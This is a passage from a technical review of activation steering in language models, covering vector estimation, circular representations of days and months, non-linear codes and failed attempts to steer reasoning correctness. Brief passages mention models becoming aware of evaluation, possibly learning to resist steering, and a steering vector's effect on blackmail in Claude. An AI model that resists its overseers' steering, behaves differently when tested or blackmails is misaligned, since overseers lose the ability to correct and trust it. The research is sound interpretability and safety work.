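Bhattarai and Alhanai favour poor estimation as the explanation. They constructed artificial activations from one known target direction and many background features, drew 400 contrast pairs, and computed the difference of means. Across 6,000 runs, the SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the computed vector and the true direction. It was only weakly correlated with the number of active background features (−0.33) and almost uncorrelated with how much the features overlapped (−0.01).

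The correlation of 0.91 is impressive, but it follows largely from the arithmetic of averaging. With n independent examples on each side, the cosine between the estimated and the true difference of means is approximately

cosine ≈ √(n·SNR / (n·SNR + 1))

For an SNR of 0.02, this gives 0.41 with 10 examples and 0.94 with 400. With n fixed, as in this experiment, a higher SNR should therefore bring the estimate closer to the true direction. The artificial data was also built to have a true direction, so the experiment can't measure how often real behaviours lack one.

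In real datasets, random noise in the average seems to be a minor problem. Braun found that for most of the 36 behaviours, the vector computed from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from all 500. The smaller sets were drawn from the larger one, which somewhat inflates the agreement. He used 250 pairs for his steering tests, and more of the same data would probably still not have made the failed vectors work.

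Braun instead attributes the failures to the fixed vector, which he considers too simple for behaviours that the model does not represent linearly. His evidence comes from testing seven styles of training prompt, with and without instructions and worked examples. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Yet the behaviours that steered badly with one style generally steered badly with the others, and no style was clearly best.

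Adding instructions to the training prompts made the pairs agree much more closely in direction but did not improve steering. With instructions added and no answer filled in, the vector from only 10 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector on most datasets. The pairs may have agreed mainly because they all contained the same instructions. Directional agreement can help rank behaviours when the prompts have the same style, but raising it by changing the prompts does not make a vector work better.

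All seven styles also used the difference of means, so they could all have missed the same good direction. Braun did not try optimised vectors on the behaviours where steering failed, which would have tested more directly whether any fixed vector could work.

There may be no single true direction to recover. A forum post by jacob g w reports several perpendicular steering vectors in one model that produced very similar behaviour. This is possible because the effect of a small push depends only on g·v. For instance, sixteen perpendicular unit vectors can each have a cosine of 0.25 with g, and would then all change m by the same amount.

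### Better vectors of the same kind

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that the choice of vector matters. The benchmark covers 500 concepts for two small Gemma 2 models. The researchers used several methods to compute a vector w for each concept from 144 examples, then tested whether w·h could detect the concept in new texts and whether adding αw to the activations could produce it. The detection score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and is low if the answer lacks the concept, ignores the instruction or is not fluent.

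| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The first three methods are equally good at detecting concepts, but their steering scores differ by a factor of more than five. How well a vector separates new examples is therefore a poor predictor of how well it steers, at least when the vectors come from different methods.

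Wu and colleagues found the same with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features. Choosing the feature that best detected a concept, instead of choosing one by its existing label, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

ReFT-r1 is a vector trained both to detect a concept and to make text containing that concept more likely. At test time it steers in exactly the same way as the difference of means, by adding a fixed vector. It scored more than twice as high as the difference of means, so a better fixed vector must have existed for at least some of the concepts. This result is consistent with Im and Li's theorem, which concerns only distances between activations.

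The training data may have put the difference of means at a disadvantage. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples, while the Gemma model being steered wrote the negative ones, often in response to different instructions. The vector would then encode writing style and subject as well as the concept. A method that also trains on the output might ignore the style and subject.

An optimised vector that steers well on new prompts is good evidence that a usable direction exists, but a failure may only mean that the training found a bad one. The supervised steering vector was also trained to make the positive examples more likely, yet it had the worst steering score.

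Even ReFT-r1 did much worse than prompting, especially on the larger model. *Steer Like the LLM* describes a method that tries to close this gap by imitating a prompt's effect on the activations. The method estimates a separate coefficient for each token position, so it can steer strongly at some tokens and barely at others, which a single coefficient applied everywhere cannot do, however good the direction is.

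### When the setting changes

A vector that works on prompts like its training examples may fail on others. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The ranking of behaviours by steerability stayed similar in Llama 2 (a rank correlation of 0.89), but less so in Qwen (0.69). Vectors transferred best between settings where the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is a drawback because people often want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

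The persona a model adopts can also change the direction for a trait. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 conference paper, describes recomputing trait vectors with the model prompted to adopt different personas. The vectors for traits such as assertiveness differed between personas, and these differences matched differences in how well the vectors steered and how well probes detected the trait. A vector computed from the default assistant may therefore steer less effectively when the model adopts another persona. A high d′ would not rule this out if all the examples came from the default assistant.

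Larger models might also learn to resist steering. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* suggests that this resistance could develop about as quickly as evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which went from early signs to a major concern in about a year and a half. The post argues by analogy and calls for better experiments on larger models.

The results discussed here show little sign so far that steering weakens as models get larger. Emotion vectors strongly changed the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model than those in most steering studies. In AxBench, the difference of means had an average steering score of 0.24 on both the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter models. The score for prompting rose from 0.71 to 1.07, so the gap widened even though steering did not become weaker. Both of these models are too small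 to settle whether steering weakens in current frontier models.

If models do resist steering, measures of separation will probably not detect it, because researchers calculate them from activations without any steering. Fan and colleagues instead predict success from measurements taken during steering. These include how far the steered activation differs from the unsteered one, how closely that difference lines up with the steering vector, and how the size of the difference changes from one generated token to the next. If the difference shrank steadily during generation while the vector was still being added, that would suggest later computation was counteracting the vector.

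## Concepts and vectors that do not behave linearly

A better estimate of the vector can't fix every failure of steering. For example, language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, so no fixed vector can move every day to the next one.

### Days and months on circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024, earlier titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*), Engels, Michaud and colleagues searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if it can't be split into features that vary independently or features that rarely occur together. A place's latitude and longitude vary independently, so they are two one-dimensional features. Dog breeds are also separate features, because only one tends to be present at a time.

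The researchers searched for circular and other multidimensional features with sparse autoencoders. Training penalises an autoencoder for using several features at once, so it tends to cover a circle with many similar directions instead of two perpendicular ones. They grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and scored the resulting shapes for irreducibility. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively. In all three, the points lay around a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

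A model may contain such a circle without being able to calculate with it. GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the two better models use their circles. They trained a probe that maps the activation at the day's token to a point on a circle. They then moved that point to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts, so that no second copy of the original day could interfere. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. Tests in Mistral with points inside and outside the circle suggested that the model identifies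 the day by the point's angle.

These circles show that not every feature is a single direction, but each circle still lies in a flat subspace that a linear probe can read.

### A step that averages out to zero

Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, starting with Monday at (1, 0). Moving from each day to the next requires a different vector.

| Day | Position | Step to the next day |
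|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | (−0.38, 0.78) |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | (−0.85, 0.19) |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | (−0.68, −0.54) |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | (0, −0.87) |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | (0.68, −0.54) |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | (0.85, 0.19) |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | (0.38, 0.78) |

The seven steps from each day to the next have the same length but different directions. They lead back to Monday, so they add up to zero, apart from rounding. The difference of means between "the next day" and "today", computed over the whole week, is therefore (0, 0).

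Applying one of the steps to every day doesn't help. The step from Monday to Tuesday moves Friday to (−1.28, 0.35), which is close to Thursday, so the model would go back a day. The same step moves Thursday to (−1.28, 1.22), where the nearest day is still Thursday.

The same reasoning applies to any behaviour. Let d(x) be the change that the activation for text x needs. By Im and Li's result, the fixed vector that comes closest on average is the mean of d(x), and the average squared error that remains is

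average of ‖d(x)‖² − ‖average of d(x)‖²

If every text needs the same change, a fixed vector can make it with no error. If the needed changes cancel out, the best fixed vector is zero, which is the same as not steering. Most behaviours presumably lie between these extremes, which fits the finding by Braun and colleagues that steering works better when the differences within contrast pairs point the same way. Cancellation may also help explain why researchers in one experiment could detect whether reasoning was correct but could not correct it by steering, since the right correction depends on the mistake.

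A fixed vector can still steer a model towards one particular day. Adding three times Tuesday's position to Friday's gives (0.97, 1.91), which is about 12 degrees from Tuesday's direction. Adding the same vector to any other day's position also gives a point closest to Tuesday's direction. Like a disposition, "talk about Tuesday" has the same destination for every input, whereas the destination of "move on one day" depends on which of the seven days the input is.

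Rotating the whole circle by a seventh of a turn moves each day of the week to the next. Adding a constant vector can't do this, but the matrix version of steering, which adds Ah + b to the activation h, could, because rotation is linear.

### What later layers can do with a constant

The derivation covers only the activation that the researcher changes. Later layers could turn a constant signal into different changes for different inputs. For example, suppose a model stores the starting day in one place and the number of days to add in another, then combines them. Changing the stored number from "two" to "three" would make the answer one day later, whatever the starting day.

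*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. The prompts gave the dates of a conference, such as January 13 to March 13, and asked for the end of an equally long period starting on May 13. The model has to work out the interval, two months, and add it to May to get July. The researchers varied all three months and isolated the part of the activation that depends jointly on the first two. They then averaged this part over all prompts with the same interval, which gave one vector per interval.

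Adding the six-month vector and subtracting the two-month one should change an interval from two months to six. The same vector is used for every starting month, so it should turn July into November for a period starting in May, and December into April for one starting in October. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, this kind of steering worked best at layers 15 to 17. From layer 18 onwards it lost much of its effect, and the vectors that worked were specific to the answer, such as November minus July. A fixed vector can therefore be enough before the model combines the interval with the starting month, but not afterwards.

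Even the earlier vectors depend on the original interval. Intervals of 0 to 11 months also form a cycle, so the twelve vectors for "one month longer" add up to zero. Later layers remove the dependence on the starting month, but no single vector lengthens every interval. The interval vectors do transfer between subjects. Arora and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the vector for the new interval with one computed from clock hours.

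*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "six months after August" by ordinary addition. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, so it may not use the circle of months for this calculation. The circle is present at the token that names the starting month. But the model has already combined the two inputs at the last token by layer 18, and a circle for the answer does not reliably appear there until layers 22 to 25.

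Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying part of the activation from one prompt into another. Copying the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying from a question about months into an addition problem usually produced the expected sum or that sum plus 100, and never a month. For some questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied activation still produced the correct sum, 30, so the model could do the addition but failed to convert the result into a month.

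These results change the causal interpretation of the circles. Engels and colleagues showed that changing the day on the circle changes the answer, which would also happen if the model read its input from the circle and calculated the answer elsewhere. The two groups also tested different models, although Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are closely related.

A fixed vector doesn't work well for ordinary addition either, because Llama also represents the sum on circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Adding 1 moves the sum half a turn around the first circle, a fifth of a turn around the second and a tenth around the third, so the steps again nearly cancel over a range of sums. On a circle with a period of 100, small sums lie on a short arc where each step is almost the same, but Feucht and colleagues found that the larger periods mattered little in these tasks. To steer the sum to a chosen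 value, they measured its position on each circle and then moved it to the position for that value, so the vector they added differed from prompt to prompt.

### Between one day and the next

A straight steering vector can also end at the right activation but pass through unsuitable ones on the way. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, it reaches (0.05, 0.22), near the centre of the circle and far from every day. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares this route with one along a curve fitted through the days. With straight steering, the model's probabilities jumped between non-adjacent days, and in some tests unrelated words became more likely than any intended answer near the midpoint. Along the curve, the probabilities shifted through the days in order. Both routes have the same endpoints,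 so the curve is an advantage only if someone wants to stop partway.

It is doubtful that the points between days on the circle represent anything in the model. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" on a day moved its representation towards the previous day and "very late" towards the next, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but the largest was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", shifted the representation about as much. Steering halfway to the next day along the circle changed the hour that the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

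Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days behave like seven separate states. Wurgaft and colleagues had steered at layer 28, near the output, where the effect is smooth. With steering at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day but changed rapidly between days. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation usually stayed near the angle of one of them and moved 21 to 27% closer to the centre. This is good evidence that a vector's length represents intensity, because Olah's example of this was an ambiguous reference to Monday that produced a shorter vector in the same direction.

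In ordinary web text, the preceding words shifted all seven days by roughly the same vector and left their circular arrangement intact. When Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared shift, the scatter within each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. The vector from Monday to Thursday should therefore work in many contexts, provided the text starts from Monday.

### Position stored as size

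A more radical counterexample comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and store all their information about it in a single state vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. They expected the state to have a separate subspace for each position. The smallest networks instead used the same directions for every position and encoded each token's position in the size of its vector.

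Suppose token a has the vector (1, 0) and token b has (0, 1), and the first three positions have the sizes 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence a, b, b is then

1 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.11)

The largest component gives the first token, a. The network outputs a, subtracts the vector for a, and is left with (0, 0.11), which gives the second token, b. It repeats these steps for the remaining tokens. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

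In this code, the coefficient of a steering vector determines which position in the sequence changes, rather than how much of a token is added. Adding (1, −1) multiplied by 0.1 to the example gives (1.1, 0.01), which is the sequence a, a, b, so it replaces the second token with a. A coefficient of 0.01 would replace the third token instead.

To test the idea, Csordás and colleagues tried to change chosen tokens in the stored sequence under three assumptions: that the network has a separate subspace for each position, that it has one for each pair of neighbouring tokens, and that it uses the onion code. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence.

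| Numbers in the state | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The smallest networks repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly, so poor performance does not explain their failure in the second and third columns. Their states had only 48 or 64 numbers, too little space for the roughly 300 directions needed to give every token at every position its own. The larger networks had enough space for linear codes. The onion method also worked on them, perhaps because it can imitate how they store positions, so its success alone does not show that a network uses an onion code.

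This refutes the strong linear hypothesis as a general claim about neural networks. It is much weaker evidence about language models, because larger networks learned linear solutions instead, and an onion code suits only information that the network reads back in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues reply that language models also have far more features than dimensions and might face the same pressure to compress, but they did not test any transformers.

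### One direction for four tasks

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) looked for counterexamples closer to ordinary steering than circular representations, which linear probes can still read, or small recurrent networks, which are unlike the models people steer. Hewitt used common language models and common steering goals. In one of the four tasks, the model has to respond in a way that a judge model rates as negative in sentiment, for instance when asked for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop.

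Hewitt found the vectors by gradient descent. The objective favours vectors that make the desired responses more likely and includes a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Such penalties normally keep the steered model close to its original behaviour.

In the first experiment, Hewitt optimised a single direction v together with four coefficients. Adding α₁v steers the model for the first task alone, α₂v for the second alone, and so on. This contradicts the assumption that intensity is scaling, which predicts that changing the coefficient gives more or less of the same behaviour. In the second experiment, he found two vectors that each steer for their own task but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task, which contradicts the assumption that composition is addition.

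It takes very few non-linear units to produce such effects. Let r(z) be a unit that outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, as many artificial neurons do. The combination

r(α − 1) − 2r(α − 2) + r(α − 3)

is 1 when α is 2, but 0 when α is below 1 or above 3. Several such combinations with different thresholds could each switch on a different behaviour as α grows. For two vectors with coefficients x and y, the units r(x − y), r(y − x) and r(x + y − 1) are enough. With x = 1 and y = 0, only the first is active. With x = 0 and y = 1, only the second is, and with both at 1, only the third. This toy example doesn't show how a language model implements Hewitt's vectors. It does show why a network with many thousands of such units per layer might contain directions that behave this way, and gradient descent is good at finding them.

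### Whether optimised vectors are natural

One objection is that vectors found by gradient descent are artificial, because they can push activations into regions that ordinary text never reaches. The model's behavior there may reveal little about how it represents sentiment. On this view, a difference of means is more natural because it comes from the model's own activations.

Hewitt rejects the distinction. He argues that averages of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and that optimised vectors steer better while preserving text quality. He accepts that a definition of naturalness may exist that excludes his counterexamples, but leaves it to his critics to formulate and defend one.

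Better steering is weak evidence that a vector represents a feature. Under the linear hypothesis, features have directions, but a direction that produces a behaviour need not be a feature. Hewitt's experiments are therefore compatible with the model having a sentiment direction that scales and adds as expected. They refute the inference that a vector that steers sentiment at one coefficient must be that direction. People who rely on optimised vectors for safety make the same inference whenever they assume that a vector will behave similarly at another strength.

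It is also hard to find a standard by which the usual steering vectors are natural. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether steering vectors break down into the sparse-autoencoder features for the same concepts. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of a small Gemma 2 model, the matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. None of the four methods therefore produces natural vectors by the standard of autoencoder features. But the autoencoders could equally be at fault, since their features steered poorly in AxBench.

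Gupta and colleagues used sensitivity to small changes as another possible criterion for whether an activation is natural. Earlier work had found that small changes to an activation have little effect in regions that ordinary text reaches and larger effects elsewhere. A critic of Hewitt could check whether Hewitt's steered activations lie in the sensitive regions. But Gupta and colleagues caution that it isn't yet clear how reliably low sensitivity identifies natural activations.

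Vectors computed from averages also break both rules. The effect of the "angry" vector on blackmail in Claude reversed at higher strength, and when Zeng and colleagues added pairs of persona vectors together, fewer than half of the pairs kept both traits. Neither result involved an unrelated third behaviour, so these failures are less extreme than those of Hewitt's optimised vectors.

A weaker position survives all of this, which is that many directions are approximately linear over a useful range. Hewitt himself grants that this is sometimes true. At moderate coefficients, the earlier approximation for the change in a behaviour's measure m needs a second term, in which H is the matrix of second derivatives of m:

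change in m ≈ α g·v + ½α² vᵀHv

The first term is linear and dominates when α is small enough. Adding two vectors u and v also introduces the term uᵀHv, which is missing from the sum of their separate effects. Almost any smooth function is approximately linear over a short enough range, so a linear response at small coefficients is weak evidence that the model represents the concept linearly. To be useful for steering, the linear range must be wide enough to change the output noticeably, as it was for the sentiment direction of Tigges and colleagues.

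Some researchers try to widen the range by changing how they apply the vector. The LessWrong post *a geometric account of activation steering through angle* describes spherical steering, which rotates an activation towards the concept's vector without changing its length. This avoids the very long activations that large coefficients produce, and it has outperformed ordinary steering on several benchmarks. The post questions whether the length needs to stay exactly constant. Spherical steering also rotates every activation towards the same vector, whatever the input, so it would not solve the problem of moving each day to the next.

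## Correct reasoning can be read but has not been steered

How to correct a mistaken line of reasoning depends on the mistake, just as the step to the next weekday depends on the day. But a fixed vector could conceivably help with every problem, for instance by strengthening whatever process a model uses to check its own work. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) searched for such a vector. They trained a tiny model on an arithmetic puzzle, found directions that predict whether its reasoning will succeed, and tried to improve its answers by steering along them.

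### A puzzle with dead ends

The puzzle, ChainSearch, comes from the numbers round of the television show *Countdown*. The player gets a list of six numbers and has to make a target between 100 and 999 by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. The player may use each number at most once, and every result must be a positive whole number. Each move replaces two numbers on the list with their result. The model writes out every move, and it can write BACK to return to an earlier list.

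In the paper's example, the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and the target is 425.

| Step | Numbers now available, largest first |
|---|---|
| Start | 75, 50, 10, 10, 6, 3 |
| 6 × 75 = 450 | 450, 50, 10, 10, 3 |
| BACK | 75, 50, 10, 10, 6, 3 |
| 10 × 50 = 500 | 500, 75, 10, 6, 3 |
| 500 − 75 = 425 | 425, 10, 6, 3 |

The solution ends with the word SUCCESS and the final answer, (10 × 50) − 75.

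Nwadike and colleagues present the list with 450 as a dead end, where the player can't reach the target of 425 without going back. This is a slip, because 450 − 3 × 10 + 50 ÷ 10 = 425. The player would reach a real dead end by adding 50, 10 and 10 to the 450, which leaves only 3 and 520. Their sum, difference and product are 523, 517 and 1,560, and 520 is not divisible by 3, so the player can't make 425 without going back.

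Nwadike and colleagues gave each point in a solution two labels. Reachability records whether the available numbers can still make the target without going back, and it can change several times within one solution. Final-answer correctness records whether the final expression equals the target. For example, (6 × 75) − 10 is wrong because it equals 440, not the target. Most tests of reasoning provide only the final-answer label, so they don't show whether the target was still reachable after each move. The researchers describe their reachability labels as exact, so the slip in the illustration may not affect the labels.

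### Where they looked for directions

The model has four layers and 3 million parameters, less than 1/2,000 the size of the 8-billion-parameter models in many steering studies. Every steering test requires the model to write new solutions, so searching thousands of vectors is practical only at this scale. Nwadike and colleagues trained the model from scratch, first on almost 7 million random explorations and then on about 808,000 solutions written by a search program that used human players' tricks. They kept all problems with the same target in the same part of the data, so the model could not pass the test by remembering solutions for that target.

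After training, 71% of the model's final answers were correct and 96% of its individual operations were valid, so its failures probably include both arithmetic errors and poorly chosen moves.

The researchers then had the model write 115,367 new solutions and built directions from them in three ways. They trained linear probes, computed differences of means, and optimised vectors directly. For the optimised vectors, they minimised

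loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(aₜ | text so far, h + v)

where a₁ to a_T are the tokens of a correct final answer and h + v is the steered activation. Each vector had to serve many problems at once. If the model's own answer was wrong, the training used the search program's answer instead.

They computed directions for the residual stream, the small network in each layer, the final activation, and every attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer's attention part). This gave 41 places for probes and differences of means, but only 30 for optimised vectors, because a change in the last layer cannot influence the probabilities of later tokens through the network. The text positions included the two numbers in a move, the operator, the result, the new list, BACK, SUCCESS and the start of the final answer.

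### What the probes could read

Nwadike and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen successful solution above a randomly chosen failed one. On 16,114 held-out solutions, the probes started well above the 0.5 expected from guessing and reached about 0.94 by the end. The rise was similar in solutions with at most eight backtracks, so it doesn't come mainly from the model getting lost in very long searches.

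Part of the rise is unsurprising, since by the end the model has written most of its solution and the probe can detect signs of whether it worked. The earlier readings matter more for steering, because there is still time to change the outcome.

The directions were most consistent in the attention heads, where a direction computed at one token of a move was usually similar to the direction at the next token. In these heads, the directions for reachability and for a correct final answer had a cosine similarity of around 0.5 when computed as differences of means. Elsewhere in the model, the optimised vectors were barely more similar to the other two kinds than random vectors would be. Nwadike and colleagues therefore began their steering tests with the attention heads.

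### What steering changed

They chose the settings on separate problems, then compared the model's answers with and without steering on the same 256 test problems. The table shows the best results for differences of means and optimised vectors at the attention heads, and the result of steering all 22 available heads with probe vectors.

| Vector | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
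|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Direct optimisation | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Probe, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 | −4 |

No variation produced a dependable gain. Steering randomly chosen heads worked about as well as steering the heads that best separated success from failure. Reversing a vector's direction did not reliably reverse its effect. Vectors for reachability did not improve final answers, and steering did not consistently make the next list of numbers more likely to be solvable. In a test with 512 problems, steering before every move, with or without steering after every new list, changed more answers but mainly made correct answers wrong. The vectors did change how long the model's solutions were and how often it backtracked.

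These samples are small. If a vector did nothing useful and each changed answer was equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 3 would occur 73% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 7 to 3 would occur 34% of the time. Direct optimisation has a net gain of 0.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −1.4 to 2.9), so the experiment can't rule out an improvement of one or two points. It does count against a large improvement, because a model that is right 71% of the time gets about 74 of 256 problems wrong, and no vector in the comparison corrected more than five. Nwadike and colleagues had planned to run any promising vector on the full set of 16,114 problems, but none of the 236 settings they tested did well enough.

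The result also comes from one very small model and one kind of puzzle. A model this size may have no process for checking its work, in which case a vector would have no such process to strengthen.

### Correctness probes in large reasoning models

Larger models do contain readable information about whether they are right. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all now well behind the best. The researchers split each model's long chain of thought, which often contained several tentative answers, wherever the model wrote something like "wait" or "alternatively". They had another model judge whether the tentative answer in each part was correct, and trained probes to predict that judgement from the last layer's activation at the end of the part. They allowed non-linear probes, but a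 linear one was often good enough.

For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.82 on school mathematics, 0.84 on competition mathematics and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The probe trained on school mathematics scored only 0.56 on the logic puzzles, little better than guessing, so it had not learned a general direction for correctness.

Zhang and colleagues used the probe to cut the chain of thought short, accepting a tentative answer once the probe gave it at least a 0.85 probability of being correct. On competition mathematics, this reduced token use by about 24% and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. Early stopping works even if the model does not use the information the probe reads, because the model has already written the right answer and an outside program only has to recognise it. Steering has to make the model produce a right answer that it would not otherwise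 have written.

Nwadike and colleagues raise further doubts about whether this shows that models internally represent whether their answers are correct. Zhang and colleagues limited the early-stopping runs to 10,000 tokens, but when Nwadike and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter model on a harder competition, 56.7% of its chains of thought exceeded that length. The competition problems were also public before the models were trained, so a probe might detect memorised answers. ChainSearch avoids the memorisation problem because the researchers controlled all of the model's training data.

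The signal may also come too late to be useful for steering. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) predicted whether Llama 3.1 8B's final answers were correct with an AUROC of up to 0.87 from the last steps of a solution, but only about 0.63 from the first steps. By the time the prediction is reliable, the mistake is usually already in the text, where every later token can attend to it. The paper also reports modest gains from intervening only when a predictor indicated likely failure, and from nudging a solution when it strayed too far from the typical path of correct ones. Both methods intervene depending on a check made during generation, whereas a fixed vector is added at every token regardless.

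### Attempts with larger models

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) is the closest counterpart to the ChainSearch experiment in a larger model. Liu studied medical exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B answers correctly in at least six of ten attempts, and called the model's wrong answers to these questions "overthinking". A probe distinguished these wrong answers from correct ones with 81.5% accuracy.

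Liu then tried 29 settings for fixed steering on 1,273 test questions. The settings included differences of means, probe weights, several layers at once and combinations of up to five directions. None reliably improved accuracy. Vectors matched to the type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to 2.4. Nine settings on a Qwen model changed it by between −0.9 and 0.8 points. The steering was strong enough to change between 38% and 56% of the answers in the runs that Liu examined in detail. A refusal vector applied with the same code worked as intended.

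The model had the medical knowledge for these questions, which by definition it usually gets right. Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy on the whole test by 7.4 points, to 72.7%. The steering vectors therefore failed even to make the model use an ability it already had.

Steering with a correctness vector for computer code did more harm than good. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, steered a small Gemma 2 model with an autoencoder feature that was active more often before correct programs than before incorrect ones. Steering fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. At those rates, it helps overall only if the model fails on more than 78% of problems. Editing the model's weights so that it could no longer write along this direction broke 83.6% of the correct programs,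 compared with 19.0% for a control feature. The edited model often wrote only comments or nothing at all, and the feature mainly promoted spaces, tabs and comment marks. The feature therefore seems to be necessary for writing code at all, whether or not the code is correct.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) did report gains. In *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, they subtracted the average activation on 700 incorrect solutions from the average on 700 correct ones and added the resulting vector to the activations of three reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Across three mathematics tests, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.9 points in eight of the nine comparisons and did not change in the other. The models sampled their answers at random, so any one of these gains could be chance, but eight gains and no losses suggest a real effect. The gains reached 2.6 points when the researchers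 selected solutions in which the final answer drew on the reasoning in an orderly way and computed the vector by other methods.

These results are compatible with the failures elsewhere, because the experiments on ChainSearch and medical questions could not have detected a gain of less than one point. The vector also may not represent correctness. Chen and colleagues picked the 700 correct and 700 incorrect solutions at random, so the incorrect ones probably came from harder problems, and the vector may encode difficulty, length or hesitation. In one model, steering with the selected solutions reduced uses of "wait" by 19%. A vector can raise accuracy by changing a model's reasoning habits, even if there is no direction for correctness.

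### Why a readable property may not steer

The correctness that a probe reads may be a by-product that the model doesn't use to choose its next move. A probe could predict failure from signs such as a long search or an awkward set of remaining numbers. Changing the activation along that direction would then change the probe's output without improving the search. ChainSearch's training makes this plausible. The model learned to imitate a search program, and in the example the program went back from a list that could still have reached 425. A model could therefore imitate its training data well without acting on reachability.

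Liu also found some evidence for this. Reading the overthinking signal through the model's own output weights was 58.6% accurate, compared with 81.5% for the probe, so most of the signal was not in a form that directly affects word choice. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a similar gap for truthfulness. A linear map recovered the truth perfectly from the activations, but small pushes along the same direction had no orderly effect on how often the model answered truthfully.

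In other cases the model does use the information, but only to judge its answer. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a simpler version of *Countdown*. After each attempt, the model wrote whether it had hit the target. Disabling three attention heads made it reject correct solutions and keep searching, so this verdict depends on a real check.

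Adding the probe's direction changed whether the model said it had solved the problem, but didn't improve its arithmetic. In one example, the numbers were 3, 38 and 87, and the target was 46. The model tried 87 − 38 − 3, which is correct, but miscalculated the result as 113 and moved on. With steering, it then reached 52 and announced that it had found the solution. Lee and colleagues give only a few such examples, but these suggest how a direction can predict correctness and affect the output without helping the model get problems right. Declaring success is much like a disposition, since the model can always say either that it has succeeded or that it hasn't.

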